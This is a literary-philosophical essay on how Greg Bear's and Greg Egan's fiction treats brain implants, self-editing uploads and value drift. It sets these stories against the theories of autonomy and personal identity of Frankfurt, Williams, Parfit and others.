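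Nearly all the praise for life inside the colony comes from characters the colony has rebuilt. It decides who returns and for how long, and those who return recommend the change. They may be telling the truth, but a colony that wanted recruits would have had them say the same things. The narrator is more reliable. Bear describes Bernard's transformation from within, writing that he can "taste the presence of the cells making up his new being". A reader who trusts the narration therefore knows that someone is still having experiences, and can rule out the simplest kind of catastrophe, in which the absorbed people are dead.

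It is much less clear whether Bernard's values still influence the colony. When he insists that he is Bernard, the cells answer, "There are many BERNARD". Each copy may care about everything the man in the isolation room cared about. If the rule about disobedient cells applies to the copies too, they could act on those concerns only where the colony already agreed.

Bear told Thacker in an interview in *Tech Flesh 2* that some people see a horror novel and others a tale of religious transcendence, but "to me, it's both". He also questioned what there was to lose, arguing that the conscious self is mostly a social interface that reacts after the fact to other, unconscious minds in the same body and is often not in charge. He said the novel forces people to meet all these parts of themselves in "a democratic debate", and "most of us get voted out of office".

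This weakens the idea that the noocytes destroy a unified person, but a self that is seldom in charge can still care about things and defend them on reflection, as Bernard does when he fears for his soul. The debate is also less democratic than Bear suggests, because the cells vastly outnumber the person they live in and can alter that person's choices.

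## Installed desires that feel like one's own in Egan's implant stories

In *Blood Music*, Michael Bernard can't tell whether the noocytes persuaded him or altered his neurons. The three narrators of Greg Egan's implant stories know exactly what has changed in their brains but still can't decide how far to trust what they now want. They all keep their own living brains, though one brain is partly artificial, so the stories don't depend on whether software can be conscious or whether a copy is the same person.

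Egan's implant stories raise a problem about endorsement, which is a mind's approval of a desire it has, judged by the values it holds at that moment. Suppose a surgeon gives a sleeping man a passion for stamps. The next morning the man will probably say he is glad of it, because he now finds stamps wonderful. He means it, but his answer is poor evidence that the surgeon did him a favour, because the passion is now among the values he uses to judge it. His opinion the night before wouldn't settle the matter either, just as Bernard's early fear of the noocytes didn't.

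### Frankfurt's desires about desires

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of what makes a desire a person's own. People have desires about their desires, which Frankfurt called second-order desires. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette and also want to be free of the craving. A second-order volition is the wish that a particular desire be the one that moves you to act. Frankfurt compared two addicts who both take a drug. One hates his craving and gives in to it against his will, while the other is glad to have it. Only the willing addict has made the desire his own. In the 1971 version of the theory, as Whittingham summarises it in a thesis at University College London, people act autonomously when they act in line with their higher-order volitions.

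Critics soon asked what gives a second-order desire its authority. If its authority comes from a third-order desire, that desire's authority must come from a fourth, and so on without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt first answered that a person can stop the regress with a "decisive commitment". Later he appealed to satisfaction, an absence of "restlessness or resistance" towards one's motives.

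*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) separates structural theories of autonomy, such as Frankfurt's, from the procedural theories of Gerald Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele. In structural theories, autonomy depends on how a person's desires fit together now. In procedural theories, it also depends on how the person came to have them, so a desire that somebody installed by force can fail to count as autonomous even if the person is happy with it.

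### What the widower wants in "Axiomatic"

In "Axiomatic" (1990), an ordinary shop sells brain implants. In a passage that Strange Horizons quotes, the device burrows into the brain, sends out tiny machines to connect with the relevant nerve cells, and then works for a set time, "anything from an hour to infinity". Some implants provide hallucinations, while others, called axiomatics, install a conviction and so remove the discomfort of being undecided.

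Patrick Anderson shot and killed Mark Carver's wife, Amy, during a bank robbery. Anderson testified for the prosecution, was sentenced to seven years and was paroled after five. Carver believes that killing is wrong, but he has bought a gun and spends three hours a week shooting at human-shaped targets. He orders an implant that will temporarily convince him that human life has no value, so that he can kill Anderson.

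Carver is the reverse of Frankfurt's unwilling addict. He wants revenge but a scruple stops him, so he buys an implant that will let him act on the desire. On Frankfurt's 1971 account, the implant helps him act on his second-order volition, so the killing looks like successful self-government. But he still thinks it wrong when he walks into the shop. The philosopher Gary Watson, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts with Frankfurt's, asked instead whether an action makes sense in terms of the person's values. By that standard, Carver is using the implant to escape his own judgment. People can want to be moved by a desire that conflicts with their values, and such a shop lets them act on it.

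The implant removes his reason for killing Anderson as well as his objection to it. If human life counts for nothing, then Amy's life counted for nothing too. Once the implant is working, his years of grief seem to him like a bad joke, but he shoots Anderson anyway.

When the implant stops, his grief and scruples come back, and he suffers badly. He had expected the conviction to vanish completely, but he remembers what it was like to be certain that Amy's death "simply didn't matter". He wants that certainty again and plans to go back to the shop for it.

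Carver's wish to make the implant's conviction permanent is worse than the killing. He killed one man because he loved Amy. Now he wants to stop caring about her or anybody else, which would leave him with no moral objection to killing anyone. He had planned to set his values aside only briefly, for the murder. If he bought the same conviction for good, he would have no values left that could make him regret it. He also wants this with the implant switched off, so he can't simply blame the device for the wish. The shop sold him a temporary change to one belief, but his memory of it lastingly changed what he wants to be, so even an edit that is fully reversible in the brain can permanently affect a person's motives.

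The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) notes that people who can't appreciate the difference between right and wrong can still govern themselves, and might do wrong without being to blame. That could excuse Carver for firing, but it doesn't excuse him for ordering the implant, because his conscience was still intact then.

### How a fixed loyalty leads to burglary in *Quarantine*

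Nick Stavrianos, the narrator of *Quarantine* (1992), is a former policeman who works as a private investigator. Like many people in his world, he uses neural mods, circuits that tiny machines build in the brain. One keeps him calm and alert on duty. Another makes him hallucinate his dead wife, Karen, and feel that he is still happily married. He is searching for Laura Andrews, a woman with severe brain damage who has disappeared from an institution, when a biomedical company called BDI catches him in its building. BDI belongs to a secret research alliance called the Ensemble. Instead of killing him, the company gives him a loyalty mod.

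He wakes knowing nothing about the Ensemble except that "it's the most important thing in my life". The mod is that belief, fixed in neurons that can no longer change, and it involves no argument, punishment or flood of bliss. His memory and reasoning still work. He knows that yesterday he would have wanted a technician to remove the mod, and that he doesn't want this now. His old goals still bother him, like pangs of conscience he no longer takes seriously.

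Nick satisfies most of Frankfurt's conditions. He wants to serve the Ensemble, is glad that he wants to, and says he feels neither trapped nor violated. Adding a third- or fourth-order desire to the conditions would not help, because the mod would shape that desire too. He is somewhat restless at first. The hallucinated Karen mocks his new faith, so he stops summoning her, and when she denounces him in nightmares he uses another mod to keep her out of his dreams. If satisfaction means an absence of resistance, people can achieve it by suppressing whatever resists.

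A procedural theory can easily show that Nick's loyalty is inauthentic, since his captors forced it on him. But Nick already accepts that they did. He considers such mods abhorrent in general but believes that the Ensemble's security justified this one. Telling him that the desire is not authentically his gives him no motive to resist it.

Nick works as a night guard for six months, and the company then promotes him to bodyguard at another research site. There Lui Kiu-chung, a scientist with the same mod, visits him at home and offers a new way to understand their loyalty. Lui's reasoning and the conclusion Nick draws from it are as follows.

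1. The mod makes them loyal to the Ensemble as a whole, and does not mention any particular director or chain of command.
2. Most of the people who run the organisation have no such mod, so they may confuse the Ensemble's interests with their own.
3. The organisation is an alliance of factions. If it split up or adopted new goals, someone would have to decide which faction, if any, truly represented the Ensemble.
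4. Only people with the mod are incapable of putting private interests first, so only they can be trusted to decide.
5. The mod is just an arrangement of neurons. "The Ensemble" therefore means whatever those neurons make them loyal to, and a member who sincerely identifies it cannot be mistaken.
6. The organisation that gave them the mods may not be the true Ensemble at all, in which case loyalty can require them to disobey it.

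Much of this is familiar from ordinary life, where an official loyal to the constitution may refuse a minister's order. The fourth step is weaker, because people who can't be selfish can still be wrong, and private wishes may influence how they interpret their duty. The fifth is the strangest. "The Ensemble" normally refers to an alliance with buildings and a payroll, regardless of the state of anyone's brain, so Nick could be mistaken about what it is. But his conduct depends on what he believes it is, and although BDI permanently fixed the strength of his loyalty, argument can still change that belief.

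He can't redefine that object at will, because he has to believe the new definition. At first he finds the idea insane, but it becomes believable when he thinks of the Reformation, in which people broke with the Church of Rome out of devotion to what they took to be the true faith.

The rebels call themselves the Canon, and each has a different idea of the true Ensemble. At one meeting they consider stealing the design of a new mod from a BDI vault. The mod copies Laura's ability to influence which of many physically possible events actually happens, which has let her walk out of locked rooms. They all favour the theft, though one member would use it to destroy the false Ensemble, another to ignore it and a third to improve it slowly from within. Nick agrees too, having decided that the true Ensemble is the mystery of Laura's ability. He was trying to solve that mystery as a detective before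 his loyalty was installed, so his old curiosity may have helped determine what he is now loyal to, though Egan doesn't say so.

Nick, who would have defended BDI with his life, then breaks into its vault, without any change to the neurons in his mod. Whether his values have drifted depends on how one describes them. He still wants to serve the Ensemble, as he did before Lui's visit, but what he would protect has changed from an organisation to a scientific mystery. Lui, who has the same mod, goes much further. He concludes that everyone on Earth should share Laura's gift and engineers an infection to spread it. The infection destroys New Hong Kong and kills a million people or more.

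During the burglary Nick uses Laura's talent himself and emerges as a version of himself without the loyalty mod. The Ensemble now means nothing to him. He also begins to feel a distaste for mods, and he tells the hallucinated Karen that he is afraid of losing her because he might not want her back. Soon afterwards he does lose her, and he thinks of the synthetic happiness he had voluntarily bought and valued for years as an obscene travesty of love. Yet he feels like a stranger who came into existence a few hours ago, rather than the real Nick finally seeing clearly, and he suspects that outside forces selected this version of him for their own purposes.

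### The man with four thousand donors

In *Reasons To Be Cheerful* (Egan, 1997), the person whose desires are changing controls the changes. The narrator, who is also called Mark, is twelve when a brain tumour begins to produce large amounts of Leu-enkephalin, a chemical the brain uses to signal pleasure. He understands that he may die but feels no fear. He comforts his weeping parents, who borrow heavily to pay sixty thousand dollars for a new treatment.

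Doctors infect Mark's tumour with an engineered virus and then give him a drug that kills infected cells. The tumour disappears, but the virus has apparently picked up the gene for Leu-enkephalin, which lets it attach to healthy neurons that respond to the chemical. The drug kills those neurons too, and Mark loses the ability to feel pleasure for eighteen years.

Frankfurt's theory describes those years well. Mark can either invent reasons for his despair or disown it as alien, and he mostly disowns it. He knows clearly what he would rather feel, but he can't feel it.

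When Mark is thirty, Durrani, a biomedical engineer in Cape Town, fills the dead regions of his brain with a polymer foam that can act as a network of nerve cells. She takes the network's pattern from about 4,000 men in their twenties or thirties, chosen from a database of 20,000 people who died without brain injuries. Where one man's neuron A connects to B and another's connects to C, Mark gets both connections. The network therefore contains all the men's tastes at full strength, whereas an average would have imposed the majority's tastes on him. Durrani expects his surviving memories to strengthen the connections that suit him and prune away the rest.

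The pruning changes the network a great deal on the first day, half as much on the second and a tenth as much on the third. After that, she can detect only background noise. Mark enjoys everything. He rates every piece of music at 18 or more out of 20, finds all food delicious and thinks every face beautiful. He feels that none of this joy belongs to him, and asks her to switch the network off.

Her team instead lets him adjust it. Mark pictures a red slider at the bottom of his field of vision, and software monitors his visual cortex and moves the real setting to match. On his first attempt, he lowers the setting for a piece by Beethoven from about 19 to 10. The music is still pleasant, but he compares it to a thrilling speech by someone who turns out not to believe a word of it.

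Mark can't choose between running and the cello by asking which he would enjoy more, as most people could, because he will enjoy either as much as he decides to. His feelings about a setting are no better a guide, since the network produces many of those too. When he raises the controls for how attractive he finds a person, he discovers that "the higher the settings, the more I wanted to increase them", and he stops only because of limits he chose beforehand.

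He could try to restore his earlier self, but that self was a boy of twelve who liked salty junk food and had never been in love. The network has made him equally attracted to men and women. He wants to be monogamous and thinks it would be simpler to choose one sex, yet the thought of losing either attraction feels like a disfigurement. He can't tell whether this objection is his own or the prosthesis "defending itself". His old brain scans aren't detailed enough to show what he would have become.

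The prosthesis controls what pleases Mark, but he can still reason, and he has kept two rules from childhood, that he should not deceive himself or hurt anyone. Using these rules and some concern for his health, he decides to crave fruit and aim for a lean body. Such values rule out many settings, but they don't determine whom he should love or what work he should do. Frankfurt's theory assumes that people already have desires for their second-order volitions to support or reject. Mark has the volitions, but his first-order desires are all equally strong, and he often has no reason to favour one except convenience.

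Eventually he turns the relevant controls down for a week, so that people seem hardly more interesting than pieces of wood, then slowly raises them as a stranger named Julia browses in the bookshop where he works. He falls in love with her. When he finally explains this, she tells him kindly that each of them chose the other. The next day she leaves a message saying that she can't carry on a relationship with 4,000 dead men. He could remove the pain in seconds but leaves the controls alone, and because he has them, his grief is also a choice. Even if the team took the software away, he would remember where his feelings had come from.

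The three men's positions compare as follows.

| Story | What changes | Who chooses, and by which values | Approval before | Approval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Axiomatic" | Carver's belief that human life matters | Carver, out of grief and a wish for revenge | Divided: he buys the implant but thinks killing wrong | Yes: he wants the indifference back |
| *Quarantine* | Nick gains a loyalty | His captors, for their own security | No | Yes while he has the mod, no once it has gone |
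| "Reasons to Be Cheerful" | What gives Mark pleasure | Mark, by health, honesty, harmlessness and convenience | Yes, uneasily | Yes, though he can't forget that he chose it |

### Whether natural desires are any better

It may be unfair to single out implants, since nobody chooses their first desires. Mark comes to this view during a visit from his father, when he reflects that his parents and ten million ancestors already have a place in his head, and wonders what difference 4,000 more can make. In his Strange Horizons review of *Quarantine*, Colin Harvey quotes a similar defence of neural mods from the novel. The defence is to question whether the wiring that people get from natural selection and "an accidental life" is really "some kind of touchstone of perfection". Harvey reads this as Egan playing devil's advocate, but the point is a good one, because nobody would have any desires of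 their own if an outside cause were enough to make a desire foreign.

Nick's loyalty and ordinary love both have outside causes, but BDI installed the loyalty for its own benefit, whereas love evolved without anyone intending it. Ordinary attachments can also weaken when they conflict with experience or with a person's other concerns. The neurons behind Nick's loyalty can't change, so his mind can adapt only by reinterpreting what the loyalty refers to. If Carver bought a permanent indifference, it would be equally impossible to correct.

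Mark's tastes do better in both respects, because he chose them himself and can revise them whenever he has a reason to. In the last scene, his father sees a storm drain emptying oil and litter into the river and asks doubtfully whether Mark is happy with the area, and Mark says he likes it there.

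## Choosing what to want in Permutation City

In "Reasons to Be Cheerful", Mark can set how much he enjoys a person or a piece of music, but his job, the needs of his body and two rules left over from childhood limit his choices. Peer, an upload in the earlier *Permutation City* (Egan, 1994), has far fewer limits. He can alter anything in his mind and has thousands of years to do so. Eventually he lets a random process decide what he will love next.

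### Copies and Durham's city

The novel's characters call an upload a Copy. Around 2050, even the richest Copies run seventeen times slower than living people. More computers don't help, because spreading a Copy over many machines takes more time to move data than it saves. Poorer Copies buy computing power on a world market and run thirty, sixty or more times slower. When a weather-control project outbids them, they stop, and Peer once loses ten hours this way without noticing. The law doesn't count Copies as human. Nearly all of them come from people who were very old or dying, yet about 15 per cent decide soon after waking that they can't live like this, and shut themselves down.

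Paul Durham, an insurance salesman from Sydney, sells rich Copies a place in a simulated city that nobody can ever switch off. He believes that any self-consistent pattern takes shape somewhere among the random events of the universe, so his world will go on for ever once it has started. He turns out to be right, at least for a very long time. Seven thousand years later the world, which its residents call Elysium, is still adding to its own computing power.

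Peer and his partner, Kate, can't afford Durham's price, but for a much smaller fee the architect of the city hides second versions of them in the city's wasted calculations. There they can watch the residents but can't speak to them.

### From David Hawthorne to Peer

Peer began as a Copy of David Hawthorne, a marketing executive of forty-six who fell sixty metres while rock climbing. Hawthorne was last scanned four years before the fall, so the Copy didn't know whether he had meant to die. Hawthorne had hoped to wake in a robot body and carry on as if nothing had happened. But he died before he was rich enough, and his investments paid only for the slowest kind of existence, in which the Copy couldn't work or hold a conversation with anyone outside. Hawthorne's friends sent recorded farewells, and the Copy got ready to shut himself down.

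Kate, another poor Copy, talked him out of it. She took him to the Slow Clubs, where everyone slowed to the pace of the slowest person present, and introduced him to the plays of Daniel Lebesgue, who founded a philosophy called Solipsist Nation. Lebesgue wanted to take whatever people revere as essentially human "and grind it into dust". Most Copies who used the name meant only that they had stopped deferring to the outside world. Hawthorne spent three enjoyable weeks with these Copies while nearly four years passed outside. Then he caught up with the news and began to cry. He told Kate that flesh and blood and real sunlight were "still the only world that matters, in the end".

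Kate offered Hawthorne a program that would remove this conviction. It would test billions of simplified versions of his brain until it found the smallest change in the strength of his neural connections that would work. Hawthorne called it "a do-it-yourself lobotomy" and asked whether he would be annihilating himself. They argued for hours about the difference between coming to accept his situation and imposing acceptance on himself, and then he used the program.

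Hawthorne agreed partly because he had been close to suicide and had little to lose. He also thought that everything inside a computer, himself included, was an inconsequential fiction, so the decision to rewrite himself seemed like one more fiction. Egan points out that he was being true to his beliefs even as he destroyed them. But his reasoning doesn't really support what he did. If nothing that happened to him mattered, neither did his unhappiness, and he had no need to cure it. The change was also supposed to be minimal, but the program looked for the least rewiring, which need not be the least change in what he cared about. He came out of it a more radical follower of Lebesgue than he needed to be.

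The Copy took a new name, Peer, and went on editing himself. He deleted petty jealousies, vanity, and a tendency to depression and irrational guilt. He had already chosen to have no patience with nostalgia, so he saw these deletions as improvements and felt no loss. Other traits came and went, and within a few days he could be a bodiless student of Sumerian archaeology, then a gourmet, then a devotee of karate. Some of his values, emotional responses and tastes survived these changes, as did his will to live.

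Peer once asked himself whether Hawthorne had died somewhere along the way. He found no answer, and "made the conscious decision to let that be enough". Elsewhere in the novel, Copies who make a "conscious decision" to be calm, or to be moved by a smile, adjust the feeling directly, so Peer may have settled the question of his survival the same way.

At this stage he still keeps his strangest experiments within limits. In one, he removes any desire for food, sleep, sex, company or a change of scenery, then climbs down a skyscraper that has no top or bottom. His exoself, a program outside his conscious mind that can adjust any part of it, stops these desires from coming back. When he later tells Kate he doesn't want to be content with everything, she reminds him of the skyscraper. He tells her that "equanimity is death" and that the skyscraper is just one setting, and he has goals again when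 he leaves it.

The invitation to stow away in Durham's city frightens Peer, because he would have to run a second version of himself. Through all his changes, there has only ever been one Peer to take responsibility. He opens a menu of stored mental states, selects the one labelled "clarity", and concludes that his attachment to being one person is his last delusion of humanity. He then agrees to go, partly because he wants to be with Kate and knows he would go mad at having missed the chance. Peer's use of the menu resembles the way people often wait until they are sober or rested to make a big decision. But if he can pick the state of mind in which he judges a change, he can also pick one that will approve it.

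### The exoself and the table legs

Seven thousand years later, Peer no longer chooses his interests. His exoself gives him a new vocation at random every few decades. When Kate sends him an urgent message, he is in a workshop making a table leg on a lathe. He grows his own sugar pine on a simulated plantation, and the warehouse next door holds 162,329 finished legs. He can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000, although he knows the exoself will probably change his vocation before then.

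Yudkowsky later used this scene, which is memorable because Peer is still highly intelligent. He had spent sixty-seven years studying the human brain, until he was satisfied that he understood consciousness, and then wrote more than three hundred comic operas in three languages. Just before he took up woodwork, he read every text on higher mathematics in the city's library and proved several important results in group theory, the mathematical study of symmetry.

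Peer found mathematics and carpentry equally absorbing, though most readers will admire him as a mathematician and pity him as a carpenter. Explaining why he was wrong is harder than it looks. None of the city's mathematicians will ever know about his theorems, so they were no more useful than the table legs. But each theorem could raise a new question, whereas Peer can learn almost nothing from his next table leg. He doesn't feel the difference, because the exoself supplies the same satisfaction whatever he is doing.

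Kate says that his work would bore "the stupidest factory robot" and asks him to be more selective about the options. Peer answers that a shorter list would only make him repeat himself sooner. He says that a wasted century is nothing to someone who will live for ever, and that if she can't stand the current phase she can freeze herself until it passes. When she asks why he can't let himself get bored and move on, he points out that she is dissatisfied most of the time. She drifts between making art and spying on the residents, with decades of depression in between. She could end this whenever she liked, so her unhappiness is as much a choice as his contentment.

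Peer is right that a mind able to change any feeling has to take some responsibility for the feelings it leaves alone. Mark discovered the same thing about his grief for Julia. But Kate can still learn something from her boredom about how she is spending her time, while Peer can learn nothing about his own life from being content.

Kate also predicts that he will come full circle and find that he has done everything before. Whether this has to happen depends on his computer. A computer with *n* bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states. If it is deterministic and receives no outside input, it must return to an earlier state after at most 2ⁿ steps and then repeat the same cycle forever. Peer can avoid this because his computer keeps growing. If all else fails, he says, he can spend a century contemplating the number one, the next contemplating the number two, and so on, enlarging his mind whenever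 the numbers get too big.

He intends this as a joke, but the proof works. Vinge feared that a mind that never grew would turn into a tape loop, but Peer shows that a mind can grow for ever, never repeat itself, and still do nothing worth doing. Peer may not even need real novelty, because a vocation he had forgotten would presumably feel new. His memory is nearly full, and on his way to a meeting he fails to remember a fountain in a square where he has stood a hundred times.

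Peer never claims that table legs matter, so his passion for them is closer to a drive than to a value. On reflection, he would defend the random scheme itself and his love for Kate, which he has protected from change. He hasn't seen her for almost ten years when her message arrives. He looks wistfully at his timber, decides that love requires sacrifices, and goes.

Kate has edited herself much less than he has, yet her values have changed more on the subject that first brought them together. She once accepted life as a Copy so completely that the program she offered Hawthorne had found nothing in her to alter. Now she envies Elysium's residents and longs to live among them as an equal.

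### Peer's plan to become a population

One day the residents vanish. Peer and Kate slow themselves down until more than a hundred trillion years have gone by outside, and nobody comes back. The empty city has stopped growing, which means the machine running them now has a fixed number of states. "They were mortal again," Egan writes. Kate says she can't survive as Peer does, by imposing happiness on herself, and that she wants to live among people.

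Peer selects "clarity" once more. He proposes that they launch a universe of their own, which he would populate by becoming a thousand people, or a million.

1. He is already an endless series of people, each happy for private reasons.
2. Only a faint thread of memory connects them. Each believes that he is the same lasting person as the others, but this belief is an illusion and a distraction.
3. These people therefore have no need to share the illusion, or to exist one after another. They might as well all live at once and keep Kate company.
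4. All that defines him now is that, from time to time, someone is happy for strange reasons of their own.
5. So when the new people are happy, they will be him.

Kate tells Peer that this would simply be dying, and that the people the software creates after he has gone "won't be you in any way". Her argument is stronger. Peer's first two claims describe his life fairly well, but the fourth is so general that it fits any contented stranger. By that standard, any resident of Elysium who enjoyed an odd hobby was also Peer, so he has no need to create anybody. The chapter ends before he carries out his plan.

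Peer can accept the plan because earlier changes have removed nearly everything that might have made him object. In 2051 he still considered certain values and tastes, and the will to survive, the core of who he was, but now he includes only happiness. The only old motive that clearly still influences him is his love for Kate, which he fixed in place long ago and which now leads him to give up everything else.

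Hawthorne might have objected strongly to Peer's offer. He worried that pressing a button would replace him with "one instant synthetic satisfied customer", and Peer now offers to replace himself with as many as a million of them. Hawthorne approved of only the first change, without knowing where it would lead. Each later version of Peer approved of the next, but none had Hawthorne's reasons to be afraid.

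### Riemann, Maria and Durham

Thomas Riemann, a rich German banker, refuses the kind of edit that Peer makes easily. As a young man in Hamburg he killed a woman named Anna. She was injured, and instead of calling an ambulance he beat her head against a wall. His Copy could delete the guilt, but tries a ritual instead. He runs an old scan of himself that believes it is the original Riemann, waking on his deathbed, and hopes that it will face what it did and absolve him. The scan loses consciousness frightened and unrepentant. "I killed Anna," the Copy says. "That's who I am." He concludes that he could escape the guilt only by editing his memories and rewriting his personality, which he thinks would be death.

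He is willing to edit himself in other ways. A few minutes later he opens a simulated drinks cabinet and makes himself "confident and optimistic". Treating his mood and his guilt differently is reasonable, since he can feel better for an evening and still believe that he did something terrible. His motives for keeping the guilt are less clear. It does nothing for Anna, and he strokes the scar he has kept from that night like a lucky charm.

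He also makes someone else suffer for it by sending the deathbed clone to Durham's city, where the clone relives the killing over and over and believes that it is in hell. It carves a running count into its stomach, and the count has passed one million. The terminal in its library has never worked, so the clone can't choose between keeping its guilt and editing it away.

Maria Deluca, a programmer, designed a simulated planet for Durham. Seven thousand years later, he wakes a Copy of her in Elysium so that she can see the life that has evolved on the planet. She has lost everyone she knew and is furious with him, but she doesn't edit her grief, and she keeps an ordinary human body that gets out of breath. *Attempting Immortality* (Farnell, 2000), an article in *Science Fiction Studies*, interprets this as an attempt to ground her identity in "the illusion of human physiology". Farnell adds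 that the novel's women cling to their bodies while its men willingly give them up. Kate doesn't fit this pattern, because she changes bodies as casually as Peer does and once leaves an empty one in his arms. A simpler explanation for Maria may be that she has been awake for only a tiny fraction of the time the others have lived.

The crisis that empties the city begins on Maria's planet. Its inhabitants, swarms of intelligent insects, work out a physics that rules out a creator, and Elysium starts to collapse. The residents escape into a newly launched world, but Durham decides to stay behind and die. He has lived for seven thousand years, everything he built is in ruins, and he has lost all his certainties. Maria, who has changed nothing about herself, tells him he has the power to choose who he is, and that if he doesn't want the past to crush him, he shouldn't let it. His face freezes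 for a moment. Then he beams at her like a child, says he has made "a few adjustments" to his mental state, and agrees to come.

Maria is overjoyed, but then wonders who has agreed. She asks herself where the line is between death and a self-transformation great enough to turn "a longing for death into childlike wonder". Durham promises to explain what he did "in the next life", and the story of these two Copies ends there.

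Durham has a better reason for his edit than Peer had for most of his. Just before it, he gently asks Maria whether she really needs somebody who knew the old world, and she says yes. He changes himself so that he can help her, and afterwards he does. His edit could be seen as a recovery, since we don't usually think a suicidal man has died when a drug lifts his despair. But Maria doesn't know how much Durham altered. He gazes at a flickering control panel as if he had never seen it before, and she can't tell whether he has recovered or been replaced by a cheerful stranger with his memories.

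### Whether immortality ruins them

Farnell blames endless life for what happens to Peer, Riemann and Durham. For all three, he writes, "the only real choice in life is the death that immortality has denied them". To him, the ways they mutilate, divide and replace themselves seem to confirm that "only the finite is bearable".

This explains Peer poorly. He first rewrote himself after three weeks as a Copy, because he was poor, lonely and close to suicide. In the twelve years after Hawthorne's death, he changed his body, personality and perceptions many times. He ran at least thirty times slower than real time, so those years were less than five months for him. He offers to turn into a population just after learning that he is mortal again. He does so for Kate's sake, and as part of a plan that would give them an endless future.

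Immortality helps to explain why Peer makes table legs, because he defends his random vocations as a way to avoid repeating himself for ever. Farnell argues that the vocations must eventually fail and quotes Kate's warning that Peer will come full circle, but leaves out Peer's reply that a growing mind need never do so. The vocations may well be pointless, but they would be just as pointless if Peer had only a century left.

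Riemann's trouble comes from a killing that took place when he was young and mortal. Endless time makes his clone's punishment far longer, but even ten years of it would be unbearable.

Durham fits the theory best because he is very old and very tired. But the reasons he gives for wanting to die are ruin and disillusion, which can also overwhelm a man of seventy. He had promised the residents immortality and has just watched it fail, so he is partly grieving the loss of what, according to the theory, destroyed him. He then edits his mind and goes on living. Farnell can count him among those who choose death only if the edited Durham is a different person, and Maria doesn't know whether he is.

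The other residents are also evidence against the theory. There are hundreds of thousands of them, some as old as Durham, and when their world begins to fail they give him six hours to build another. Farnell concedes that the Copies' eventual fate is "equivocal" and that new worlds like this might succeed. Peer can make himself content with anything and has hardly any standards left by which to refuse, a problem he would have had even in an ordinary lifetime.

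### Where self-transformation becomes death

In *The Makropulos Case*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (1973) gave the classic argument against living for ever. He took his example from Karel Čapek's play about Elina Makropulos, who has used an elixir to stay forty-two for three hundred years. Everything that could happen to a woman of her character has already happened to her. She has become bored, cold and indifferent, so she stops taking the elixir and dies.

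Williams thought anyone hoping for immortality faced a dilemma. If your character stays the same, you will eventually be bored. If it keeps changing, a being may live forever, but you have much less reason to look forward to its life. He held that for an endless life to be worth wanting, it must clearly be you who lives it, and it must connect with the aims that make you want to survive.

Peer seems to avoid the dilemma by switching boredom off. Williams had already considered a similar case. He allowed that an immortal might always be content if somebody removed his awareness of other times, interests and possibilities, but he thought a person may escape boredom simply by failing to notice enough, which describes Peer at his lathe well. Peer does show that an endless life needn't feel tedious. He does much worse on the condition about aims, because Hawthorne wanted to carry on with his old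 life, and a warehouse of table legs would have given him no reason to survive.

In *Living Forever*, a mailing-list post, the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg (2001) was far more hopeful. He agreed that anybody who lives for a very long time has to change, and that even slow change will eventually produce someone extremely different. But he disagreed with people who conclude that immortality is pointless because you die anyway by turning into a stranger. He thought of himself as "a pattern perpetuating itself forward through time", a process that strives for various goals and values. He had already been someone very different in the past and didn't mind. Nor did he see why change should eventually reverse every important thing about him.

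He added that boredom is useful, because without it "you would end up in infinite loops too often". He suggested that people might learn to regulate it or, better, fill their lives with things worth doing. His list for that day included a book, several papers, a program he wanted to write and some sushi, and he thought he could live like that for a few billion years.

Peer has found another way out of the loops. His exoself moves him on after a few decades, much as boredom would, but it works like a timer, regardless of whether he is working on a promising proof or making another table leg. Peer is also an awkward example of a process that strives for goals. Sandberg's interests grow out of one another, and he can say why he wants to read the book, whereas Peer's next vocation has nothing to do with his last one, and the only goals that carry over are Kate and the scheme itself. Sandberg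 was right that change need not destroy everything important, but the example of Peer, who protected very little, suggests that a mind with this much freedom has to decide what to protect.

In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) offered a way to measure such changes. He distinguished two relations between a person at different times. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or keeping a belief or desire. It comes in degrees and fades with time. Psychological continuity is a chain of overlapping strong connections. I may have few direct links with myself at age five, but each day of my life connects strongly with the next, so the chain is unbroken. Parfit argued that these relations are what matter in survival, and that when they hold only partly, the question "Is it still the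 same person?" may have no deeper answer.

Parfit's best-known example here is a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman, a socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist. In middle age he does ask her to revoke the document. Parfit thought that she could reasonably feel bound to the young man she made the promise to, and believe that her middle-aged husband could not release her from it.

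On Parfit's account, the chain from Hawthorne to the carpenter is probably unbroken. A new vocation changes what Peer wants to do all day, but he keeps his love for Kate and many of his memories. The direct links to Hawthorne have almost gone, and by the end Peer regards him as "a dead stranger". Peer and Parfit agree that the idea of one lasting person matters less than people suppose, but Peer takes this much further. Parfit would want to know how many memories, intentions and desires the new population will share with Peer, while Peer intends to give up even continuity of memory.

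Unlike Hawthorne, the nobleman also has someone to speak for his earlier self, his wife. Kate is the only one who knew Hawthorne at the time of his first edit, and she talked him into it. Peer does use his exoself somewhat as the nobleman uses his wife, but only to protect his love for Kate.

Riemann is closer to the nobleman, since both men say they would die if they lost one particular thing. Saying so shows what a man cares about most, but it doesn't determine whether he would survive the loss. If Riemann deleted his guilt and kept nearly all his other memories, affections and plans, most of Parfit's direct links would remain. Riemann might still be right to refuse, because it can be wrong to forget a killing even if you would survive doing so.

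Yudkowsky proposed a much simpler test in March 2000, while arguing again with den Otter about whether uploading was safer than building an artificial intelligence. If you keep no shred of your "thoughts, emotions, and initial motivations", he wrote, the result is not you, and you are as dead as if you had shot yourself. This covers only total loss, so it doesn't say how much has to survive. Peer passes easily while he is at the lathe, because he still has his protected love for Kate and some fading memories. The test therefore gives very little assurance to somebody like Hawthorne.

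Another observation in the same message fits Peer better. Yudkowsky reported that the more he practised changing himself, the less anxious he became about changing other things. His introspection is only slight evidence, but Peer's life follows the same pattern. Hawthorne argues for hours over his first edit. Peer later removes any part of his personality that offends him, and in the end he gives up his whole identity in a single conversation.

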